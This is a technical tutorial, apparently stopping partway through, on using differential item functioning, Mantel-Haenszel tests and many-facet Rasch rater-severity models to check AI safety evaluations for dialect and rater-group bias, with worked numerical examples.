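# Testing alignment evaluations for group-dependent bias with differential item functioning and rater-severity models

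## What a group difference in evaluation scores can mean

Developers evaluate language models for safety and helpfulness by having people or other language models rate the models' answers to a set of prompts. The scores often differ between groups, such as prompts in different dialects or raters from different backgrounds. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis and many-facet Rasch models are two families of statistical methods for finding out where such a difference comes from.

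Both families of methods come from educational testing, where they are used to check whether questions are fair to different groups of candidates and whether examiners are equally strict. NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, part of the technical documentation of the US national school assessment, describes the basic method for checking questions. Statisticians match students from two groups on overall proficiency, then test whether the matched students have the same odds of answering a question correctly. Applying this method to language models is newer. According to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), discussion of DIF around these models has mostly been about using the models to test humans.

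In a hypothetical case, a developer writes a set of prompts in Standard American English, rewrites each one in African American English, and gives both versions to the same model. Raters judge 78% of the answers to the Standard American English prompts safe, compared with 70% for the African American English prompts. At least four causes, alone or in combination, could produce this eight-percentage-point difference, and each requires a different fix.

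The model may simply behave worse in one dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score other models' answers. When the text was translated into African American English, the reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For a prompt that asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in Standard American English but scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher in African American English.

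A group difference may also come from how the prompts were rewritten. Mire and colleagues used rule-based translation, and in an earlier check of such translations of social media posts, student speakers of the dialect rated them 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A model that does worse on unnatural sentences is not necessarily biased against the dialect. The problem is worse when rewriting makes one group's prompts less realistic than the other's. Raters in *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated ways of writing, found rewritten prompts less realistic than real ones, and rewrites in one of the two registers less realistic than rewrites in the other. Most evaluations of dialect bias seem vulnerable to this problem, since De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*,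 report that most have relied on synthetic, stylized or decontextualized text.

Researchers can check how much of a gap the rewriting explains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) took real tweets, translated them into Standard American English and back, and compared the sentiment labels that models gave to each version. Gemma-3's labels for the two dialects matched 84.9% of the time. The figure was 86.6% among tweets whose label was the same after the round trip and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the second figure, so changes introduced by translation probably explain little of the mismatch for this model.

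A third possibility is that the answers are equally safe but the raters score them differently. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive". Raters' views of the language may also affect how they judge the content. To guard against this, *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on model safety in African languages, rates safety separately from linguistic quality, so a clumsy refusal can still count as safe. Using language models as raters creates another problem. In an early *AfriGuard* experiment, up to 70% of their judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, so any score would be based only on the remaining cases.

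Finally, different raters may have scored the two sets of answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale between three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 model answers. Far smaller differences could account for the whole gap in the invented case. Suppose a lenient rater passes 82% of answers in either dialect and a strict rater passes 62%. If the lenient rater scores 80% of the Standard American English answers but only 40% of the African American English ones, and the strict rater scores the rest, the average pass rates are 78% and 70%. That gap comes entirely from the difference in the raters' severity and the uneven way the answers were divided between them.

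### Putting models and prompts on one scale

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has separate terms for these things. The construct is the property that the evaluation should measure, here the safety of the model's answers. An item is one unit of the test, here one prompt. The examinee is what the evaluator wants to assess, here the model, and a rater is a person or language model that assigns the scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) point out in *Rating the Raters* that language models now serve as examinees, as judges of other models and as raters of human text, and that standard practice tends to combine the effects of examinee, items and rater in a single score.

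Evaluators can't observe safety directly, so they infer it from many responses. The inferred position on the construct is the latent trait, written θ (theta) and measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 78% chance of a safe answer means odds of 78 to 22, or about 3.55, and the logarithm of that is 1.27. A 70% chance gives 0.85, so the gap in the invented case is 0.42 logits.

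| Logits | Odds | Probability | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% | 10% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 30% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 90% |
| 3 | 20.09 | 95% | – |

The last column uses an approximation from *Logit and Probit*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps. Between −2 and 2 logits, the percentage is roughly 50% plus 20 points per logit. Outside that range, the same difference in logits corresponds to fewer percentage points. For example, a difference of 0.42 logits separates 78% from 70%, but it also separates 95% from about 92.6%. This is one reason to compare groups in logits.

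The Rasch model is the simplest way to connect θ to the responses. It gives the probability that an examinee gets a score of 1 (here, that the answer counts as safe) as

P(X = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty. Only the distance between θ and b matters. When they are equal the probability is one half, so b is the point on the scale where an examinee has an even chance. In a safety test, a prompt with a high b is one that easily draws an unsafe answer. A model at θ = 1.27 passes a prompt of difficulty 0 with probability 78%, and a prompt of difficulty 2.27 with probability 27%. (Many-facet Rasch models subtract one more term, for the severity of the rater.)

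In an exam, the groups are groups of candidates, but in the invented case the dialect belongs to the prompt rather than to the model being tested. An evaluator can still use the same mathematics by counting each model as two examinees, one taking the test in each dialect. Standard American English is then the reference group, used as the basis for comparison, and African American English is the focal group, which the evaluator is checking for bias.

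### Impact and differential item functioning

Impact is a difference between groups in average scores, whatever its cause, so the eight points are impact. Some authors reserve the word for a difference in the latent trait itself. DIF is narrower. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes it as the chance of a correct response depending on the examinee's background even after accounting for ability. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992), an Educational Testing Service report, states the principle as the need to "compare the comparable".

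Formally, an item is free of DIF if

P(X = 1 | θ, group) = P(X = 1 | θ)

and shows DIF if the probability on the left still depends on the group once θ is fixed. The groups may well have different values of θ, and that alone is not DIF. If half the students in one school have never studied algebra, their school will score lower on a perfectly good algebra question.

The evaluator has to estimate θ from the same responses used to test for DIF. Suppose that every prompt in the invented case has difficulty 0, and that the model's θ is 1.27 in Standard American English and 0.85 in African American English. The pass rates are 78% and 70%, no item shows DIF, and the model is less safe in African American English. Alternatively, suppose that θ is 1.27 in both dialects and every prompt is 0.42 logits harder in African American English. The pass rates are the same as before, but every item shows DIF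 and the model is equally safe in both dialects. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give the general argument: adding any constant to the trait of everyone in one group, and the same constant to the difficulty of every item for that group, leaves θ − b unchanged. Collecting more responses therefore cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The evaluator needs an assumption from outside the data, typically that certain items, called anchor items, work the same way in both groups.

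The responses can show how the difficulties of items change relative to each other. If rewriting makes one prompt 0.8 logits harder relative to a second prompt, adding a constant to every prompt's difficulty will not remove that change. But as Wallin and Huang note, the contrast does not reveal which of the two prompts changed.

If a bad rewrite ruined a handful of prompts, those prompts should stand out from the rest. But if raters subtract the same 0.42 logits from the score of every answer to an African American English prompt, no prompt stands out, and the penalty lowers θ, the estimate of the model's safety, just as a less safe model would. A prompt flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) isn't necessarily a bad rewrite either, since a model that misreads one grammatical construction will also produce DIF on the prompts that contain it. Deciding whether flagged DIF is unfair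 requires a separate judgement.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

An item can shift by the same amount for every examinee, or by different amounts at different levels of the trait. To describe both, Wallin and Huang use a model in which items also differ in discrimination, meaning how steeply the probability rises with θ. The difference between the groups in the log-odds of a score of 1 is then

δ + γθ

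The DIF is uniform if γ = 0 and δ ≠ 0, because the shift is then the same at every θ. If γ ≠ 0, the shift varies with θ and the DIF is non-uniform. The plain Rasch model gives every item the same slope, so it has no parameter for non-uniform DIF.

Here is how one prompt of difficulty 0 might behave, with a uniform shift of δ = −0.5 in one column and a non-uniform shift of γ = −0.5 in the other:

| θ | Reference group | Focal group, uniform DIF | Focal group, non-uniform DIF |
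|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 73% |

The uniform shift is constant in logits but not in percentage points. It is a drop of about 12 points in the middle of the scale and 6 at θ = 2. In the last column, the less safe models do better on the focal version and the safer models do worse. If half the models were at θ = −1 and half at θ = 1, both groups would average 50% on this item, and an evaluator looking only at averages would see no difference.

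Definitions of non-uniform DIF vary slightly. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes it as the advantage switching from one group to the other as ability (θ) changes, as it does in the table. Wallin and Huang count any shift that varies with θ, even if the same group is ahead throughout the relevant range.

### Why averages and agreement statistics are not enough

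Averages clearly cannot settle the invented case, since a less safe model, harder prompts and an uneven split of raters have each reproduced the same 78% and 70%. Many evaluators therefore report how well their raters agree as well. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes as a chance-corrected reliability coefficient. It works with any number of raters, with categories or ordered scales, and with missing ratings. The formula is

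α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, applies the usual thresholds: above 0.80 is reliable, 0.667 to 0.80 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable.

Ratings can be biased even when alpha is high. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing the same systematic bias. If all the raters wrongly fail the same eight African American English answers in every hundred, alpha is 1. It would also be 1 if those answers really were unsafe, or if they were unsafe only because the rewritten prompts asked for something else.

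A low alpha is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the lenient and strict raters from the invented case judge the same 100 answers. The lenient rater passes 82, and the strict rater passes 62 of those and no others. They disagree on 20 answers, and alpha is about 0.51, well into "unreliable", although they never rank two answers in opposite order. Similarly, reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reached an alpha of only 0.443 but agreed strongly on which systems were better. Some of them consistently scored higher or lower than others. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) goes further, arguing that raters of very different severity should disagree about the same comment and that what matters is whether each rater is consistent.

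But low agreement can reflect more than harmless differences in strictness. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had an alpha of −0.203 on one rating factor, which is worse than chance. Interviews suggested that they held incompatible ideas of what a good answer to a patient is, which correcting for strictness would not reconcile.

Raters can agree fairly well even when the rating scale does not work. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate whether social media comments call for violence, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Alpha was 0.758, but a stronger option did not consistently require a more hateful comment, so the options were not properly ordered.

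Calculating alpha separately for each dialect does not solve these problems. If one pool of raters judged the Standard American English answers and a stricter pool judged the African American English answers, the raters within each pool could agree almost perfectly, and the two alphas would not reveal that the pools apply different standards.

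## Choosing the groups and collecting ratings that can be compared

When separate pools of raters judge the two dialects, no later analysis can distinguish a stricter pool from a less safe model without an outside assumption. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding, before collecting ratings, what to treat as the examinee, item, rater and group, and which raters will see which answers.

### One table, two measurements

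Suppose four raters judge three chatbot conversations, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Conversation B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversation C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The row totals rank the conversations, and A ranks as the safest. In this ranking, the conversations are like examinees and the raters are like exam questions, ranging from easy (rater 1 passes everything) to hard (rater 4 passes nothing). The column totals rank the raters by leniency, and rater 1 is the most lenient. The raters are then the examinees, and the conversations are the questions.

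Both readings use the same equation. If θ is a conversation's safety and α is a rater's severity, the log-odds of a "safe" rating are θ − α. When θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. An evaluator who is measuring raters can call −α the rater's leniency and −θ the conversation's difficulty. Leniency minus difficulty is then −0.5 − (−1), which is again 0.5. As Linacre (1994) notes in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, the Rasch model makes no distinction between persons and items.

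The meaning of DIF depends on whether conversations or raters are treated as the examinees. If conversations are the examinees, the groups are groups of conversations, and a rater shows DIF by judging conversations in one dialect differently from equally safe conversations in another. If raters are the examinees, the groups are groups of people, and a conversation shows DIF when equally lenient raters from two groups judge it differently.

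The evaluator may also be able to choose the items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall label "unsafe". An evaluator can analyze the overall label, with one rating per rater and conversation, or the 16 separate answers, which makes the safety question another facet. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2009) uses "facet" for each variable in the model, such as raters, tasks or scoring criteria. The overall label is simpler to analyze, but it treats a rater who objected on one question the same as a rater who objected on all 16.

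### What the groups are groups of

"Bias against a group" can refer to at least four comparisons, which need different data:

| What is grouped | Example | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Black and White raters | Whether equally strict raters from both groups judge a conversation differently |
| Models | Models from two developers | Whether equally safe models differ on a particular prompt |
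| Versions of a prompt | Standard American English and African American English | Whether rewriting makes a prompt harder relative to the others |
| People named in the content | Comments about Black people and about White people | Whether a rater's severity changes with the target |

Some questions require two kinds of group at once. To test whether raters respond differently to hate speech about their own group, an evaluator has to know both who the rater is and whom the comment is about. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 50,070 social media comments labeled by 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, marked the identity groups it targeted and described their own identities. A companion paper, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), adds a term to the model for each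 combination of annotator identity and target identity.

In this corpus, raters also judge which group a comment targets, so the groups can be uncertain too. Krippendorff's alpha for the targets was above 0.60 for every identity group except age, which is better than for the questions about hatefulness but far from perfect. For one analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol applied a stricter rule, keeping only the 5,990 comments that had at least four human raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on a single target. This makes the groups less ambiguous, but it excludes comments whose target is disputed and perhaps many that attack people on two grounds at once.

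It's easy to mistake a rater's demographic group for a property of the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from DICES in which every prompt has a demographic profile. The paper describes the source data as 43,050 samples, which is exactly 350 conversations times the 123 people who rated them. The profiles in DICES describe the raters, so the benchmark appears to assign a rater's race or age to the prompt. If so, a difference between its groups of prompts would not show how models treat prompts from or about those groups.

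### Crossed, linked and disconnected designs

In a crossed design, every rater rates every item. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States for DICES-350, and each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters supplied 104 × 350 = 36,400 overall ratings. No rater's total is low because of being assigned worse conversations, since they all saw the same ones. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* calls this design ideal because it allows direct comparisons between all raters and all the things they rate.

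Crossing, in which every rater rates every item, takes a lot of work. The median time per conversation in DICES-350 was two minutes, so a typical rater needed almost 12 hours to rate all 350. Crossing is much easier when the raters are language models. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine of them rate all 5,990 comments.

A crossed version of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus would have needed about 558 million pairs of rater and comment. The researchers used a linked design instead, with 26 comments per annotator, or about 290,000 pairs. The appendix to *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* explains the method:

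1. The researchers sorted comments into groups of four that covered the range from supportive to very hateful, according to a preliminary prediction.
2. They randomly assigned each group to four batches, so that four annotators would review each comment.
3. To each batch of 20 such comments they added six from a set of 70 reference comments, which they had chosen by hand to illustrate each level of the scale.

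Even when two annotators have no comment in common, a chain of other annotators and shared comments connects them. The 70 reference comments keep these chains short because each has more than 200 annotations. Covering the whole range from mild to severe in every batch also matters, because ratings of mild comments alone would reveal little about how an annotator treats severe ones. The resulting estimates of annotators' severity had a reliability of 94%.

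Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated large assessments with sparse connections and found that shrinking the linking set affected the estimates for raters more than those for examinees or tasks. This is a problem for a bias audit, where the raters' severity is often in question. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having all raters score the same linking set when the budget allows only one rating for most cases.

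The size of that set should depend on the number of raters and the precision needed. *How Much is Enough?*, a set of answers to practical questions about Rasch analysis, calculates that with 1,000 examinees and an 80% success rate, seven shared items are enough to link two scales with a standard error of 0.03 logits. It suggests using ten, in case some items turn out not to work the same way. Panels of safety raters are far smaller. By the same formula, 20 raters would need about 350 shared conversations for that precision, or about 31 for a standard error of 0.1.

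#### When nothing connects the panels

In a disconnected design there are no chains between some of the raters. Suppose panel A rates only model X and passes 73% of its answers, while panel B rates only model Y and passes 60%. In logits the results are 1.0 and 0.4, a gap of 0.6. Each result is the model's safety minus the panel's severity, and all of these solutions fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Safety of X | Safety of Y | Severity of A | Severity of B |
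|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the models differ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the panels differ | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both differ equally | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Y is actually safer | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes* warns that there are infinitely many others. More ratings would not rule any of them out, but the software can still print a single answer if the analyst adds a constraint. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* discusses the equivalent problem of students who each attempt only one of five tasks. An analyst who believes the tasks are equally hard can fix their difficulties at the same value. If the tasks were assigned at random, the analyst can instead assume that the groups of students have the same average ability. Either assumption attributes the whole gap to the factor that was not held equal. In the example above, X is estimated to be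 0.6 logits safer if the panels are assumed to be equally strict, and panel B is estimated to be 0.6 logits stricter if the models are assumed to be equally safe.

Comparing raw pass rates also requires an assumption. *Judging Plans and Facets* points out that raw scores are comparable only if all judges are equally severe, so anyone who reports "73% against 60%" as a difference between models is making the assumption in the first row of the table.

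Multilingual evaluations can easily produce disconnected data. Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* gives the example of Russian students who take Russian items and American students who take American items. Analyzing both datasets together does not make the students comparable. The same holds if Swahili speakers rate only Swahili answers and English speakers rate only English ones. Bilingual raters who judge both can connect the data, but the evaluator then has to assume that they are equally strict in both languages.

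### How many raters a group comparison needs

A yes/no rating carries the most information about a rater when the chance of either answer is 50%. The information is then p(1 − p) = 0.25, so n ratings have a total of n/4, and the standard error is the square root of 4/n:

SE of one rater's severity ≈ 2/√n

With 100 ratings, that is 0.2 logits. Linacre gives 3/√n as a reasonable upper limit, for ratings where one answer has about an 87% probability.

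A comparison of two groups has a second source of error. Raters within a group differ from one another, and the evaluator has only a sample of them. If the standard deviation of severity within each group is σ and each group has m raters, then

SE of the gap between groups ≈ √(2(σ² + 4/n)/m)

Take σ = 1.5 logits. If the average rater passes 70% of answers, a rater one standard deviation stricter passes 34%, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient passes 91%. The standard errors are then:

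| Ratings per rater | One rater's severity | Gap, 20 raters per group | Gap, 200 raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 350 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

With 20 raters per group, the standard error stays at about 0.47 however many items each rater sees. An 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 1.3 logits, the difference between passing 50% and 79% of answers. Detecting the 0.42-logit gap between pass rates of 78% and 70% would take about 200 raters per group.

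It is therefore usually better to recruit more people than to ask each person for more ratings. Seven thousand ratings per group could come from 20 raters who judge 350 conversations each, or from 280 raters who judge 25 each. The standard error of the gap is 0.48 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, though the second design needs good links and some extra allowance for uncertainty about the conversations. (The figure of 1.5 is an assumption. If raters in a pilot study turn out to be half as varied, the standard errors for the gap roughly halve.)

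Treating the 7,000 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.03 instead of 0.48. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) avoids this error by using multilevel models, which include a separate term for each rater and each conversation.

The same arithmetic limits how much random assignment helps a disconnected design. If 20 raters are randomly assigned to panel A and 20 to panel B, the panels have the same expected severity, but their actual averages will typically still differ by about half a logit, so a gap of 0.6 logits between the models could easily be due to chance.

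### Recording who the raters are

The corpora differ in the demographic information they include. DICES-350 raters reported their gender, race or ethnicity, and age group after they had finished rating, and could choose not to answer. Annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus could also give their sexual orientation, religion, education, income and politics, and could select more than one race. Aroyo and colleagues describe such categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. It seems worth asking a more direct question where one is available. For a dialect audit, whether a rater speaks African American English is probably more relevant than the rater's race.

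A balanced rater pool can still have small groups. DICES-350 was designed for 120 raters, ten in each of 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After the removals there were 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 White raters, so the 12 planned combinations averaged fewer than eight raters each. The difference between two combinations of that size has a standard error of about 0.77 logits if σ is 1.5. The Measuring Hate Speech pool is much less balanced, with over 80% of annotators identifying as White, but it is so large that a group making up 2% of the 8,472 annotators who passed the quality checks would have about 170 members. Even so, non-binary annotators, at less than 1%, were too few for the companion paper to include in its comparison of ratings by gender.

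When groups are small, researchers are tempted to merge categories or draw conclusions from very few people. Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one who chose "other" and two who preferred not to say into a group of seven. They did this to protect the raters' anonymity, which is a good reason, but the estimate for this group does not describe any actual population. They also report that education had a distinctive effect among the ten Indigenous raters. At best, education would split these raters into two groups of five, and with σ = 1.5 the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.95 logits.

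Quality checks can also change the groups. Of the 19 raters removed from DICES-350, 14 were men and 5 were women, and none were Latine. This may reflect who did careless work, but some criteria are riskier. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand. Such a rule can catch sincere members of a minority with different standards. Sachdeva and colleagues' criteria for removal included extreme severity, and removing severe or lenient annotators makes the remaining pool look more uniform than the one they recruited. An evaluator should report removals by group and repeat the analysis with the removed raters included.

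Recruitment can also tie group membership to other factors, such as where raters live. The 252 raters studied by Homan and colleagues came from three phases of data collection. The first two used 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India, with quotas for gender and country. The third used 350 different conversations and only American raters, with quotas for race, gender and age. South Asian raters in the first two phases probably lived mostly in India, while those in the third lived in the United States. A change in their ratings between phases could therefore come from the conversations, the country or the recruitment. The models include a term for phase, but it cannot separate these causes. In addition, 44 raters did not give their race.

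To separate ethnicity from country, an evaluator needs raters of the same ethnicity in both countries, recruited in the same way and rating at least some of the same conversations. DICES-350 and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus recruited raters only in the United States, which avoids the problem but means that neither can show whether its group differences would hold elsewhere.

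## Testing single items for differential functioning

After collecting the ratings, the evaluator can test each conversation separately. In the examples below, the raters are the examinees and the conversations are the items. A response of 1 means the rater flagged the conversation as unsafe, so θ is how readily a rater flags conversations.

The evaluator first chooses a measure of how readily raters flag conversations, sorts raters into sets with similar scores, compares the two groups within each set, and calculates the size of any difference. After correcting for the number of conversations tested, the evaluator removes suspect conversations from the matching measure and repeats the analysis.

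### Choosing a matching variable

The simplest measure of a rater's readiness to flag is the total number of conversations they flagged. An estimate of θ from an item response model also works. Maeda and Lu analyzed over 42,000 school test questions and sorted students into ten ability levels by estimated θ. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) had only a few dozen language models as examinees and used three levels.

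Wide bands make matches easier to find but less close. If the reference raters in a band are on average 0.3 logits more inclined to flag than the focal raters, every conversation will seem to have roughly 0.3 logits of DIF in that band, even if none has any.

Under the Rasch model, the total used for matching should include the conversation under test. Suppose two conversations are equally easy to flag. Among raters who flagged exactly one of them, half will have flagged the first, whatever their θ. Once raters are matched on the total, θ gives no further information about which conversations they flagged, so without DIF the two groups must have the same chance of flagging the tested conversation. If the total leaves out that conversation, raters from the group readier to flag will tend to have a slightly higher θ than raters with the same total from the other group, and the difference will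 look like DIF. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* also recommends keeping the studied item in the score, because studies found that detection was more accurate that way. This makes little difference with hundreds of conversations, but it could matter on a ten-question form.

The guarantee depends on the equal slopes of the Rasch model. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, examined when matching on total score and comparing item curves give the same result. If slopes differ and one group has a higher average θ, steep items can seem to favor that group. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organization ACT, found a similar pattern in real exams, where highly discriminating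 items more often favored White examinees. In its follow-up simulation, however, neither discrimination nor the other factors it varied produced more false flags than expected.

A total can also mix two traits. A rater who flags insults readily but dangerous advice rarely could have the same total as a rater who does the reverse. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* describes the same problem with two examinees at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) on two abilities. If one type of rater is more common in the focal group, conversations about dangerous advice will show DIF caused by matching on the total. Using a separate total for each kind of content reduces this problem but leaves fewer conversations in each total.

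### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test questions a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel had published in 1959 for biostatistics. It needs only a table of counts for each matched band. In this invented example, 190 reference raters and 184 focal raters judge one conversation, and the evaluator has sorted them by how many other conversations they flagged:

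| Other conversations flagged | Reference: flagged / not | Focal: flagged / not | Reference rate | Focal rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 20 / 30 | 20 / 60 | 40% | 25% | 2.0 |
| A middling number | 40 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 67% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Many | 72 / 8 | 36 / 8 | 90% | 82% | 2.0 |
| All raters | 132 / 58 | 86 / 98 | 69% | 47% | 2.59 |

The odds ratio is the reference group's odds of flagging divided by the focal group's. Without matching raters by band, it is (132 × 98) / (58 × 86) = 2.59. Part of that figure reflects a general difference in readiness to flag, since 42% of the reference raters are in the top band, compared with 24% of the focal raters. Within every band, the ratio is 2.0.

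Real data are never so tidy, and the bands usually give different ratios. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate combines them. For band k, let A and B be the numbers of reference raters who flagged and did not flag, C and D the same for focal raters, and n the total. Then

α = Σ(A_k D_k / n_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / n_k)

Here that is (9.23 + 10.00 + 4.65) / (4.62 + 5.00 + 2.32) = 23.88 / 11.94 = 2.0. Larger bands count for more, as do bands in which both groups are well represented. A band with no focal raters contributes nothing because it allows no comparison between the groups.

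To test whether α differs from 1, the evaluator works out how many reference raters would have flagged the conversation if group made no difference within a band. In the lowest band, 40 of 130 raters flagged it, so the 50 reference raters should account for 50 × 40 / 130 = 15.4 flags. They supplied 20. The expected numbers for the other two bands are 35.0 and 69.7, against actual counts of 40 and 72, and the total excess is 11.9 flags. The variance of a band's count is

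(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (n²(n − 1))

which adds up to 17.2 over the three bands. After subtracting 0.5 as a correction for counts being whole numbers, the test statistic is (11.9 − 0.5)² / 17.2, or about 7.6. With one degree of freedom this gives p ≈ 0.006. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

### How large is the difference?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs large American exams, puts the odds ratio on a scale called Delta:

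Δ = −2.35 ln α

One logit is 2.35 Delta units, so in the example Δ = −2.35 × ln 2 = −1.63. On an exam, a negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group, but here it means only that focal raters flag the conversation less often than matched reference raters do. The term "favored" therefore does not apply to either group.

The standard error comes from

Var(ln α) = Σ(U_k V_k / n_k²) / (2(Σ A_k D_k / n_k)²)

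where U = AD + αBC and V = A + D + α(B + C). The three bands contribute 25.6, 28.3 and 12.6 to the top line, so the variance is 66.5 / 1,140 = 0.058. The standard error is 0.24 logits, or 0.57 Delta units, and a 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from −2.74 to −0.52.

ETS sorts items into three classes, using both the size of Δ and its uncertainty:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Size below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 |
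| B, intermediate | Significantly different from 0 and at least 1.0 in size, but failing one of the requirements for C |
| C, large | At least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0 |

The example conversation meets the size requirement for class C, since 1.63 is more than 1.5. But class C also requires the estimate to be significantly greater than 1.0, which at the usual one-sided 5% level means exceeding 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.57 = 1.93. It doesn't, so the conversation is in class B. With about 825 raters and the same flagging rates, it would have been in class C.

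Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* restates the boundaries as 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If half the reference raters at some level flag a conversation, the lower boundary corresponds to 39% of focal raters at that level flagging it, and the upper boundary to 35%. The figure in the example is 33%.

The C rule avoids flagging items on the basis of noisy estimates, but it misses many items with real differential functioning. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that its detection rate is often low even in large samples. This is partly because, if an item's true Δ is exactly 1.5 in size, about half of all estimates will be smaller than 1.5 in size, however many people take part. If the true value for the example conversation is −1.63, a repeat of the study with the same numbers of raters would put it in class C only about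 30% of the time. An audit meant to find problems should therefore also examine B items.

Odds ratios are hard to picture, so ETS reports a second measure. Dorans and Holland explain that ETS analysts use Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the percentage-point differences across the bands, usually weighting each band by its number of focal examinees. In the example, the focal rate is lower by 15.0, 16.7 and 8.2 points in the three bands, and the weighted average is 13.9 points. The unmatched gap was 22.7 points, so matching removed about 39% of it.

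The effect-size measures can classify the same item differently. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* compared them on survey answers from 180,553 adolescents about eight health complaints. For trouble sleeping, the difference between 11- and 15-year-olds was negligible by one measure's traditional cut-offs, moderate by another's and large by the Delta index. Because the cut-off can determine whether an item is investigated, an evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

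### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel assumes that the odds ratio is roughly the same in every band. Suppose instead that another conversation produced these counts, with 60 raters from each group in each band:

| θ | Reference: flagged / not | Focal: flagged / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 / 40 | 10 / 50 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 40 / 20 | 50 / 10 | 0.4 |

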